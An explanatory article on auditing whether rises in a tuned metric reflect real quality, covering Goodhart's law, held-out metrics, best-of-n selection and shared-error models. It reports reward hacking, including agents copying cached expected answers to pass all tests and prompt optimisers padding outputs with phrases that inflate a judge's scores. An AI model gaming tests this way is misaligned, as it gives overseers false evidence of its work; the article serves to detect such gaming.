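# Checking Whether a Rise in an Optimised Metric Reflects Better Quality, Using Independent Measures

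## How a score can rise while quality does not

Developers often improve an AI system by tuning it to raise a score, such as the share of tests its programs pass or the grade another model gives its essays. The score is a proxy for quality, which is harder to measure. It can rise because the outputs got better or because they contain more of whatever the measure wrongly rewards. To find out which, developers score the same outputs with measures not used in the tuning and read a sample of the outputs, much as education researchers check gains on a high-stakes school test against a second test.

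In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build, among other things, a database that answers SQL queries. The agents could run a set of tests that each covered one feature, such as selecting rows, joining two tables, grouping rows or filtering the groups. One finished program passed all of these tests but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined the same features in a single query. The program had a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces shared no information, so the grouping code could not find a column that a join had added. According to the written specification, users would combine features, so the hidden tests added no new requirements.

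The user wanted a working database, so that is the *quality* here. The pass rate on the visible tests is the *target metric*, the score that someone trains, selects or prompts a system to raise. Many papers call it the proxy. The pass rate on the hidden tests is an *audit metric*, a measure of the same quality that has no influence on the system and serves only to check it. Both metrics estimate quality imperfectly. *Exploitation* means raising the target metric through its errors, without a matching rise in quality.

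Papers more often call this reward hacking, but they disagree about what the term covers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as optimisation that makes true quality worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also includes cases where the score rises and quality stays flat. The wider definition is more useful for an audit, because a higher score is already misleading if quality has not improved.

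### How a metric gets into a system

Developers mostly use other models to score answers that no program can check. A reward model learns from human choices between pairs of answers and gives higher scores to the kind of answer people chose. Because a single number summarises everything people liked, a confident tone or neat formatting can raise it even if the substance is no better. A judge is a language model that grades outputs according to written instructions. Developers can change those instructions in minutes, but the grades still reflect the underlying model's blind spots. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, a judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

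A metric can shape a system in several ways. The most obvious is training, in which the system produces outputs, the metric scores them, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Using a metric to filter training data can also raise a model's score on that metric, and this is easier to overlook. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) trained small translation models on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, picking each model's examples with one of three quality metrics. For English to Chinese, each model beat the others on the metric that had picked its data, though none had been trained to raise that metric directly. Most of the other metrics also showed an improvement over randomly chosen data, so much of the gain was probably real, but the scores could not show which filter was best.

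Developers can also use a metric to choose among finished outputs, or among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Pombal and colleagues had a translation model produce 20 candidates per sentence and kept the one that scored highest on a metric called COMET. The average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, but the average score on chrF, a simpler metric that counts the character strings a translation shares with a human one, fell from 43.23 to 39.75. The fall is a reason to doubt that the COMET gain reflects better translations. It does not prove that they got worse, because overlap counts are crude and can give a good paraphrase a low score. The distortion was stronger with this kind of selection than with filtering.

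Finally, optimising a prompt can raise the score without improving quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running automatic loops that rewrote prompts for contract and compliance review and kept the changes that scored well. In one loop, the optimiser made the system wrap every explanation in stock phrases that raised the judge's scores. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision in finding actual defects did not change. The test sets had only 9 to 100 cases, so the figures are imprecise, but the rise is far too large for one or two cases to explain.

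Prompt optimisation can also produce real gains while worsening something the metric does not score. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three prompt optimisers and found that exact-match accuracy on a question-answering benchmark rose by 21 to 34 points. Valid citations, a format requirement that the lenient metric did not score, fell by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points. Han and Kim traced this apparent trade-off to response length. The new prompts made the model reason before answering, and under a 200-token limit many responses ended before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, those failures vanished and accuracy rose further.

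### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

This general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People usually quote a later version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording it in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularising that version in 1997.

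Goodhart's law, the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is overstated. A metric that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. The damage depends on which outputs the metric misjudges and how optimisation reaches them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this damage can occur.

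Regressional Goodhart occurs when a score measures quality with some noise. A very high score usually reflects both high quality and a lucky error, so selecting the top scorers also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the simplest model, the score is quality plus random noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, quality still rises with the score but only half as much, so an output that scores two points above average is, on average, one point above average in quality.

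El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimising a metric depends on how often its errors are very large (the tail of the error distribution). If the tail is long, optimising the metric harder can lower true quality.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outputs into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit is a good guide to storm damage except in the worst storms.

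Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that does not advance the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

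Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out this mechanism because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies. Four years later, agents in some of Wahi's runs found cached result files, copied the expected answers and passed all 47 cases. The same setup scored 68.1% in a sealed environment without file access.

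These categories are more useful for explaining a failure than for diagnosing one, because a score that rises while quality falls fits several of them. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap* that attributing a failure to any one category requires evidence of its mechanism as well as the symptom. To show that answer length affects the score, for instance, an evaluator would have to pad answers without adding content and check whether the score changes.

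### New items and new metrics

The standard safeguard in machine learning is *held-out data*: new items, scored with the same metric. It exposes *overfitting*, a gain that holds on the items used for tuning and shrinks on others. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 code directories until its ratings matched the reference ratings exactly 80% of the time. Across the full set of 54 directories, the match was 51.9%. (Another model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54, so the change of rater may account for part of the drop.)

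A flaw in the metric itself also affects the scores on new items. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) give a clear example in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained a model to summarise news articles, using ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE measures how far the wording of a summary overlaps with that of a human-written one. They then tested the model on articles it had never seen. For 100 of those articles, five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which system had written it.

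| Training method | ROUGE-1 on unseen articles | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human summaries (baseline) | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Raising ROUGE only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone also raised scores on held-out articles, so a check for overfitting would not have revealed a problem. But the summaries were much less readable. One, about a Formula One race, ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." but scored 50.00, while the baseline's more readable summary scored 41.58. Combining the two training methods raised ROUGE by less but improved the human ratings. Anyone choosing by ROUGE on held-out articles would have picked the worst of the three systems.

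Held-out items and held-out metrics therefore answer separate questions, a point that Wahi also makes. Crossing them gives four possible checks:

| | Same metric | New metric |
|---|---|---|
| **Same items** | Confirms that the score rose. Cannot detect overfitting or a flaw in the metric. | Detects exploitation of flaws peculiar to the target metric. Misses overfitting, and any error that both metrics make. |
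| **New items** | Detects overfitting. Misses flaws in the metric. | Can detect both problems, but cannot tell them apart without the other checks. Misses any error that both metrics make. |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares scores from the judge used in training with scores from a panel of three stronger judges. All of them grade the same responses against the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores comes from the judging. The comparison cannot reveal a criterion missing from the rubrics, because every judge would miss it. *Rubric Dropout* changes the prompts as well as the judge. Every 20 training steps, it collects responses to unfamiliar prompts and has both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade each one. Using both judges helps distinguish overfitting to the training prompts from exploitation of the training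 judge, since either could explain a poor score from the stronger judge alone.

Reports of held-out results often blur the distinction between overfitting and judge error. On his largest set of contract cases, Wahi found that one round of prompt optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The similar gains are fair evidence against overfitting, but they don't show whether the judge was right, because the same kind of judge graded both groups.

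### Exploitation without intent

A score can rise without better quality even when the system isn't trying to cheat. Zhao and colleagues say the agent behind the failed database was not deliberately gaming its tests; the fault arose because it worked through the features one at a time. A small model in Wahi's framework paper shows that keeping whatever scores highest is enough to cause the problem, even without an agent.

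Imagine a system with five possible outputs. Half the time it produces a worthless one, 30% of the time a middling one worth 0.5, and 16% of the time its best, worth 0.9. The metric scores these three about right. It badly overrates the other two. One appears 3.5% of the time and is worth 0.4 but scores 0.92; the other appears once in 200 draws and is worth 0.1 but scores a perfect 1.0. Now draw several outputs and keep the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-n. The averages follow by arithmetic:

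| Outputs drawn | Average score of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.102 |

Selection from eight draws more than doubles the quality, but selection from a hundred gives a slightly worse result than taking the first output, even though the score keeps rising. The same system could produce overrated outputs all along, but they are too rare to matter when there are few draws. The most overrated output has a 4% chance of appearing at least once in eight draws and a 99% chance in a thousand. A clean audit at one strength of selection therefore does not rule out problems at a stronger one.

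Real metrics need not produce this rise and fall. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), quality may instead improve throughout, decline from the start, or dip and then recover as selection gets stronger. The drift towards overrated candidates does occur outside toy models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports it in models that control robots, where spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates helped only modestly.

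An optimisation loop can even select a broken candidate because it scores better. In an early version of one of Wahi's loops, an optimiser was rewriting the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, aiming to bring its ratings closer to those of experts. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the software recorded a default of 3 for each missing one. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the experts' ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the empty prompt as its best candidate. Every component had worked as specified, and the problem went unnoticed until a human reviewer found it.

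## Setting up the comparison and calculating how much of a gain transfers

An audit compares the optimised system with its *baseline system*, the same system before tuning. The order of the steps matters because someone who has already seen the results can pick the best-looking metric, items or checkpoint, even without meaning to.

1. List every point at which the target metric influenced the system.
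2. Choose the audit metrics, the test items and the decision rule, and write them down.
3. Run both systems on the same items and save the outputs.
4. Score all the saved outputs with both metrics.
5. Repeat at several strengths of optimisation.

### Tracing each metric's influence

The list in step 1 should include rewards, data filters, prompt edits and any choice among checkpoints or candidate outputs. The same places should be searched for the audit metric, because it stops being independent once its scores affect the system. *PsyEvo* (2026) describes such a search for a counselling agent that keeps learning while in use. External judges grade transcripts of the agent's sessions, and a "write-path audit" checks whether their grades get into the agent's prompts, stored evidence or training losses. A correlation between the agent's internal reward and a judge's scores cannot replace this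 check. The correlation was 0.56 for one judge, which could happen whether or not that judge's scores had leaked into training.

Developers can cause a leak too. If they look at the audit scores, adjust the prompt and run the audit again, they are tuning on the audit metric.

### Setting aside the final test items

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to improve judges that look for missing facts in AI-written notes of medical consultations. They used pairs of notes that were identical except that one lacked a fact. The score was the share of pairs in which the judge rated the incomplete note lower, with ties counting half, so guessing would give 50%. An optimiser rewrote the judge's prompt using 45 consultations and kept the rewrites that did well on another 20, the acceptance set. Fox and colleagues set aside a further 47 for a final test.

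They did this for two prompts, one that checks a list of facts against the note and one that rates the note as a whole. A "win" is a pair that only the new prompt ranked correctly or, when ties are involved, a pair that the new prompt ranked better.

| Prompt | Change on the 20 acceptance consultations | Change on the 47 held-out consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a list of facts | +5.2 points (8 wins, 3 losses) | −2.3 points (8 wins, 13 losses) |
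| Rates the whole note | +7.3 points (13 wins, 10 losses) | +0.4 points (40 wins, 36 losses) |

The 5.2-point gain was weak evidence from the start because it rested on only 11 pairs. If neither prompt were better, each pair would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur 23% of the time (p = 0.23). This p-value still overstates the evidence because it doesn't account for the optimiser having picked this prompt from nine candidates.

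A small p-value on the acceptance set would not have settled the matter either. At a similar rate of false alarms, the new whole-note prompt flagged 12 of the 48 incomplete notes in the acceptance set, against 1 for the original (p < 0.001). On the held-out consultations it flagged 11 of 131, against 17 for the original. (The held-out test ran each judge eight times per note instead of once, which may explain part of the reversal.)

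Fox and colleagues had decided beforehand to save a new prompt only if it beat its baseline on the held-out consultations, so they saved neither. In an earlier round they had used a looser rule and saved the winner. That prompt wrongly flagged 2 of the 22 complete notes in the tuning data (9.1%), but 21.9% of the complete notes in new data.

Two of their other precautions apply to most audits. They split the data by consultation, because notes from the same consultation share a transcript that would otherwise appear on both sides of the split. They also measured the baseline on the held-out consultations before the search began. Three runs of the original whole-note judge on the same pairs gave 62.2%, 64.9% and 53.1%, a range of 11.8 points, which is much larger than the 0.4-point gain. An evaluator with only one baseline run could easily mistake this variation for an effect.

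Choosing among checkpoints creates the same problem. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured its size by splitting the test questions in half. They picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The difference between the two gains is the *same-item optimism*:

same-item optimism = gain on the items used to choose − gain on the other items

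Across 75 training runs, with 200 random splits of the questions for each, the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 percentage points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 on the other half. The difference between these gains, called the optimism, was 1.29 points (95% interval 1.01 to 1.59), so almost all of the apparent gain came from choosing and scoring on the same questions. Even a rule that favoured checkpoints that agreed with the others, without using the correct answers, had an optimism of 0.31 points. Gains therefore normally shrink somewhat on new items after selection, even if the metric has no flaw to exploit.

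The choice of baseline also affects the result. In 60 of the mathematical runs, Chang and colleagues picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on separate validation questions. On the test questions, this checkpoint beat the one with the lowest validation loss by 0.71 points, but beat the last checkpoint by only 0.01, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Reporting only the first comparison would make the selection method look useful, when keeping the last checkpoint might have worked as well.

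### Scoring the same saved outputs

A language model can give a different output each time it runs, so both metrics should score the same saved outputs. Otherwise, some of the disagreement between the metrics may come from differences between the outputs.

Both systems also need the same settings, including token limits and the amount of reasoning allowed. In the clinical-notes study, one prompt had the judge list the facts in the consultation before checking the note. The same prompt scored 54.6% when the judge had no room to reason and 66.9% when it did. If the baseline had run under the tighter setting and the new prompt under the looser one, the gain from extra reasoning would have looked like a gain from the prompt.

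When both systems run on the same items, the evaluator can make a *paired* comparison by subtracting the baseline's score from the optimised system's score on each item and averaging the differences. This removes much of the noise from some items being harder than others. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) optimised the prompts of an agent that writes research reports with citations. On 500 held-out tasks, the agent's average score for citation quality rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% interval of about ±0.028. If the two versions had run on separate sets of 500 tasks, the interval would have been about ±0.036, and narrowing it to ±0.028 would have taken roughly 800 tasks for each version.

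The evaluator should also report how many items improved, declined and stayed the same, because the average alone does not show this. In this case, 287 improved, 147 declined and 66 stayed the same.

Lumer and colleagues calculated the interval with a *bootstrap*. This method draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. But the study's 500 tasks covered only 254 topics, and tasks on the same topic may succeed or fail together. It would have been safer to draw whole topics, as Fox and colleagues did with consultations.

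The interval also describes only one optimised prompt. When Lumer and colleagues repeated the optimisation twice, the held-out gains were 0.130 and 0.112, both above the first prompt's interval of 0.051 to 0.107. One run is enough to audit a particular prompt, but several runs are needed to support a claim about the optimiser.

### Measuring at several strengths

Quality can rise at first and fall later, as in the earlier best-of-n example. Comparing only the start and the end cannot distinguish a steady gain from a larger one that has partly disappeared. The evaluator can therefore score intermediate points as well, using several checkpoints for a trained model, several values of n for best-of-n, and the versions from successive rounds for an optimised prompt.

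In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model's rating from its own reward model rose from 1808.3 to 1971.5 between training steps 320 and 460, while its rating from a separate reference judge fell from 802.8 to 501.5. An audit that stopped at step 320 would have missed the fall. The two rating scales are not comparable, so only the directions of change can be compared, and the fall does not prove that people would have liked the later outputs less.

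A good average correlation between the target metric and human ratings does not remove the need for these measurements. The correlation covers all outputs, whereas optimisation favours those with the highest scores. Two metrics can therefore agree with people equally well overall and still lead to different results. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, describe the gain in human ratings as a curve:

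gain ≈ A√d + Bd

Here *d* measures how far optimisation has shifted the distribution of outputs (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution). *A* depends on how closely the metric and the human ratings vary together. *B* describes how the curve bends, so if *A* is positive and *B* is negative, the gain starts to level off. A modest set of outputs, each with at least two human ratings, is enough to estimate *A* and *B* before any optimisation.

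The forecast applies only to gentle optimisation. Choi and colleagues tested it up to *d* = 0.10, which is less than the *d* of about 0.19 produced by keeping the better of two random outputs. In a small experiment with training, the gain was only about half of what the idealised curve implied. The forecast can help an evaluator decide whether to start optimising, but it cannot show at what point a strong optimiser will begin to do harm.

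### The transferred gain

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, propose a simple summary of the result. They score the first and last checkpoints with the metric used in training and with a panel of judges that had no part in it, then divide one rise by the other. The *transferred gain* is:

transferred gain = rise in the audit metric ÷ rise in the target metric

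A value of one means the audit metric rose by as much as the target metric, which is evidence of a real improvement unless both metrics have the same flaw. A value of zero means the audit metric did not rise. The target metric's gain may then have come from exploitation, or the audit metric may be too coarse to detect the improvement. A value below zero means the audit metric fell while the target metric rose.

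Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both rises beside the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when the target metric has barely moved. If the target rises by 1 point and the audit by 0.5, a half-point error in either can double the ratio. If they rise by 20 and 10 points, the ratio is also 0.5, but the same error barely changes it. Reporting both figures also prevents readers from mistaking a shared fall for a gain, since a drop of 4 points in the target and 2 in the audit gives 0.5 too.

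Small samples can produce odd ratios too. Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 of their held-out tasks with a judge from another model family. The gain was 0.129 under the new judge and 0.069 under the original judges, so the transferred gain was about 1.9. This is some evidence that the improvement did not depend on the original judges, but 12 tasks are too few to show that those judges underestimated the gain.

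Both rises must be measured on the same items, preferably new ones. In the same study, the gain was 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose the prompt and 0.079 on the held-out tasks. Both gains used the same metric, so the ratio of the second to the first, 0.39, is not a sign of exploitation, though it could be mistaken for one. The gain was probably smaller on the held-out tasks because the prompt had been selected on a small, noisy set. The optimiser had also filled nearly half of the winning prompt with answers to training questions, but even on those questions the prompt gained only 0.090, so memorised answers explain little of the difference.

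The calculation should compare each metric's rise from baseline, rather than its final score, because one metric may be stricter than the other. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reference panel gives credit for a criterion only if all three judges agree. Such a panel can give lower scores than a single judge, even to baseline outputs, and subtracting the baseline score removes that constant difference.

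Wan and colleagues also suggest calculating, at each checkpoint, the share of outputs passing the training metric that the panel rejects. For rubrics, evaluators can calculate a similar share for individual criteria, known as an exploitation rate.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team has optimised a summarising system to raise its score from a judge, which rates summaries on a scale of 0 to 100. The audit metric is the average of two human readers' ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The team runs the old and new systems on 200 new articles and scores every summary with both metrics.

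| Article | Judge, old → new | Difference | Readers, old → new | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 → 71 | +13 | 3.0 → 3.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 66 → 74 | +8 | 3.5 → 3.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 49 → 67 | +18 | 2.5 → 3.0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 75 → 72 | −3 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 200 | 62.0 → 70.0 | +8.0 | 3.10 → 3.26 | +0.16 |

The two scales have different units, so dividing 0.16 by 8.0 would be meaningless. One solution is to divide each rise by the standard deviation of the old system's scores on that metric, which measures how much the scores vary between articles. If the standard deviations are 10 points for the judge and 0.8 for the readers, the rises become 0.80 and 0.20 standard deviations. The transferred gain is 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.

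For the intervals, the team draws 200 articles at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all four scores for each article together. It recalculates both rises and the ratio, then repeats the process 10,000 times. If the differences have standard deviations of 12 points for the judge and 0.90 for the readers, the intervals come out roughly as follows:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
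|---|---|---|
| Rise in the judge's score | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Rise in the readers' rating | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Transferred gain | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.45 |

The new summaries are probably a little better, since the interval for the change in the readers' rating lies above zero. The new system would pass a decision rule that required only a rise in that rating. But the judge's score greatly overstates the improvement, and the team should find out what else raises that score before optimising further.

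Random disagreement among readers increases the standard deviation of their ratings, which makes the rise look smaller after conversion. The ratio can therefore be somewhat below one even without exploitation. Using more readers per summary would reduce this problem. Two metrics with the same unit, such as two pass rates, need no conversion.

### Tracking both metrics during training

If the audit metric is quick enough to compute, developers can calculate it throughout training without letting it affect the model. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. They also recorded whether each answer was right (+1), wrong (−1) or missing (0). Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The responses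 had grown to the 256-token limit, leaving no room for the answer at the end.

Sahoo and Shenk summarise the two series of scores in two ways. The *rolling correlation* at time *t* uses only the most recent scores, with a window *W* of 128 in their experiment:

rolling correlation(*t*) = correlation between target and audit scores from *t* − *W* to *t*

They expect the correlation to be near one for a healthy metric and to drift towards zero or below for an exploited one. It ended at −0.020 but had been near zero for the whole run, so it shows that the reward was a poor guide to correctness, but not when the exploitation began. By the end, most responses also had an audit score of 0 because they contained no answer, and a correlation is hard to interpret when one of the scores barely varies. A high correlation does not guarantee safety either, because the better responses in each window could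 still get the higher rewards while average quality fell from one window to the next.

The *regret gap* compares the averages directly. It subtracts the audit metric's rise from the target metric's rise, after converting both to the same units:

regret gap(*t*) = [*T*(*t*) − *T*(0)] − α[*A*(*t*) − *A*(0)]

*T* and *A* are the smoothed target and audit scores. The conversion factor α is their covariance divided by the variance of *A*, calculated over the first tenth of training, when the method assumes the two scores rise together. A gap of zero means the scores have kept pace. In the legal experiment, the gap ended at 1.097 units of reward without a matching rise in correctness.

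The assumption behind α was doubtful in this experiment. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, all within the first tenth of the run, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. The formula also fails if the two metrics are unrelated in that period, because α is then close to zero and the regret gap equals the rise in the target metric, however much quality improves. Scaling by the baseline's standard deviations, as in the worked example, avoids this problem. The gap there would be 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 standard deviations, and unlike the ratio, it stays stable when the target metric has hardly moved.

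## Choosing an audit metric that does not share the target metric's errors

An audit metric must give better outputs higher scores, and its errors must be unrelated to the target metric's errors. A metric can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Random numbers share no errors with any target metric, but they carry no information about quality. A newer version of the target metric may track quality well and still overrate the same outputs as the old one.

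Most of the evidence on this comes from machine translation, where researchers have many metrics for the same task and regularly collect human ratings. The two requirements often conflict there. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared metric scores with human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations. The rank correlation was 0.335 for XCOMET-XL, a neural network that learned from human ratings, but only 0.044 for chrF, the count of shared character strings. So chrF barely tracked quality in this case, although a simple count is unlikely to share many errors with a neural network. (Metrics had selected many of the rated translations, so the correlations might differ for ordinary ones.)

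### A linear model of shared error

A simple model shows how far a shared error can distort an audit. It splits each score into three parts:

target = quality + shared error + target's own error

audit = quality + shared error + audit's own error

The shared error might be a bonus that both metrics give to a confident tone. The model assumes that the parts are independent of one another and normally distributed, with an average of zero. Selecting outputs by their target score then raises any other quantity *X* in proportion to its covariance with the target:

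average rise in *X* = rise in target × covariance(*X*, target) ÷ variance(target)

Suppose first that the metrics share no error, and that quality and each metric's own error all have a variance of 1. This is the earlier example of regressional Goodhart with an audit metric added. The target metric has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with quality, so if selection raises the target by 2, quality rises by 2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1. The audit metric's covariance with the target is also 1, so it also rises by 1, which matches the real gain.

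The transferred gain in this case is 0.5, even though the target metric's errors are purely random, so there is no consistent flaw to exploit. An evaluator should therefore expect a ratio below one after any selection.

Under the model, if both rises are measured in standard deviations, the audit metric's rise should equal the target metric's rise multiplied by the correlation between the two metrics before optimisation. A rise well below that suggests that something beyond ordinary shrinkage has happened. The evaluator should calculate the correlation and the standard deviations from several baseline outputs for each item, because selection is between outputs for the same item.

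Now suppose that half of each metric's error variance is shared, so the shared error and the error unique to each metric both have a variance of 0.5. The target's variance is still 2, and quality still rises by 1. But the audit's covariance with the target is now 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the audit rises by 2 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 1.5, which overstates the real gain by half.

| Relation between the errors | Rise in target | Rise in quality | Rise in audit |
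|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the error variance shared | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| All the error variance shared | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Half shared, but with opposite signs | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row covers a feature that raises one score and lowers the other, so the audit understates the gain. For example, free wording might raise a neural metric's score and lower an overlap count.

Testing more items does not remove shared error. If the audit metric shares half of the target metric's error, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of 1.5, when the real gain is 1. More items do help if the audit metric is merely noisy, because its own error averages out, but not if it is insensitive. An audit metric that responds to quality only a tenth as strongly would rise by about 0.1 if its errors were unrelated to the target's, and the real gain could be mistaken for no gain.

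A high correlation between two metrics is not evidence that their errors are unrelated. In the model it is 0.5 without shared error and 0.75 with it, so the worse audit metric looks more reassuring. To separate agreement about quality from agreement in error, an evaluator needs outside ratings. If two people rate each output independently, and their errors are unrelated to each other's and to the metrics', then:

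shared error = cov(target, audit) − cov(target, reader 1) × cov(audit, reader 2) ÷ cov(reader 1, reader 2)

In the half-shared case, this gives 1.5 − 1 × 1 ÷ 1 = 0.5, which is the variance of the shared error. A negative result means the errors tend to have opposite signs. The estimate applies only to the kind of outputs that people rated, so ratings of the baseline would not reveal a shared flaw that appears only after strong optimisation.

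### Heavy-tailed errors

With normally distributed errors, quality rises by the same fraction of the target's gain however strong the selection is. The earlier best-of-n example behaved differently because a few outputs had very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the general case of keeping only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit, where the score is again quality plus an independent error.

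Whether raising the score threshold keeps improving the average quality of the kept outputs depends on whether the metric's error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If it is, and very high quality is sufficiently rarer than very large error, average quality returns to its level before selection as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score is then much more likely to come from ordinary quality and one enormous error than from high quality and a moderate error. If the error's tail is thin, like that of a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

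An independent audit metric can detect a heavy tail in the target metric's own error, because the audit score falls back to its baseline while the target score keeps rising. A heavy tail in the error that both metrics share is more dangerous, because the strongest selection then keeps outputs with a very large shared error, which raises both scores almost equally. The transferred gain therefore approaches one even though quality has not improved.

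Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in real reward models. When they scored 16,000 passages from a chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, the rewards were roughly normally distributed. This suggests that the reward model's errors also have thin tails, although the researchers could not search every possible text. Yet other experiments with reward models have found that quality falls under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because real errors depend on quality.

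Kwa and colleagues give an example of how a metric that is unbiased on average can still fail among the highest-scoring outputs. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. The metric is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from average quality, and has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. Its average error is zero at every level of quality. But only the middling outputs can score above their true quality, so they dominate the highest scores, and even the strongest selection cannot raise average quality much past one standard deviation above the mean. Kwa and colleagues put this limit at the mean itself, but it is one standard deviation higher because the best of the middling outputs need the smallest error to reach a high score.

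### Metric interference in machine translation

Pombal and colleagues use the term *metric interference* for tuning a system with one metric and then evaluating it with the same metric or a related one. Their clearest results concern *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a way of choosing among candidate translations without a human translation to compare them with. It has four steps:

1. The model translates the same sentence many times.
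2. A metric scores each candidate against every other candidate, treating the other one as if it were a correct human translation.
3. The software averages each candidate's scores.
4. It keeps the candidate with the highest average.

The method assumes that a translation close to most of the model's other attempts is less likely to contain an unusual mistake. But a mistake that appears in many candidates raises the scores of the translations that contain it. This risk is particularly high with metrics such as MetricX, which compares translations with one another without using the source sentence.

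The COMET experiment described earlier used this method. The table shows English-to-Chinese results for translations chosen using different metrics. The baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely next word each time. COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are neural networks. MetricX estimates errors, so a lower MetricX score is better.

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
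|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Whether an audit confirms COMET's gain depends on the metric it uses. In one of the four translation directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, MetricX improved while BLEURT fell slightly and chrF fell further. In the other three, BLEURT rose along with COMET and chrF still fell, so an evaluator who used only BLEURT would have approved the method in those directions.

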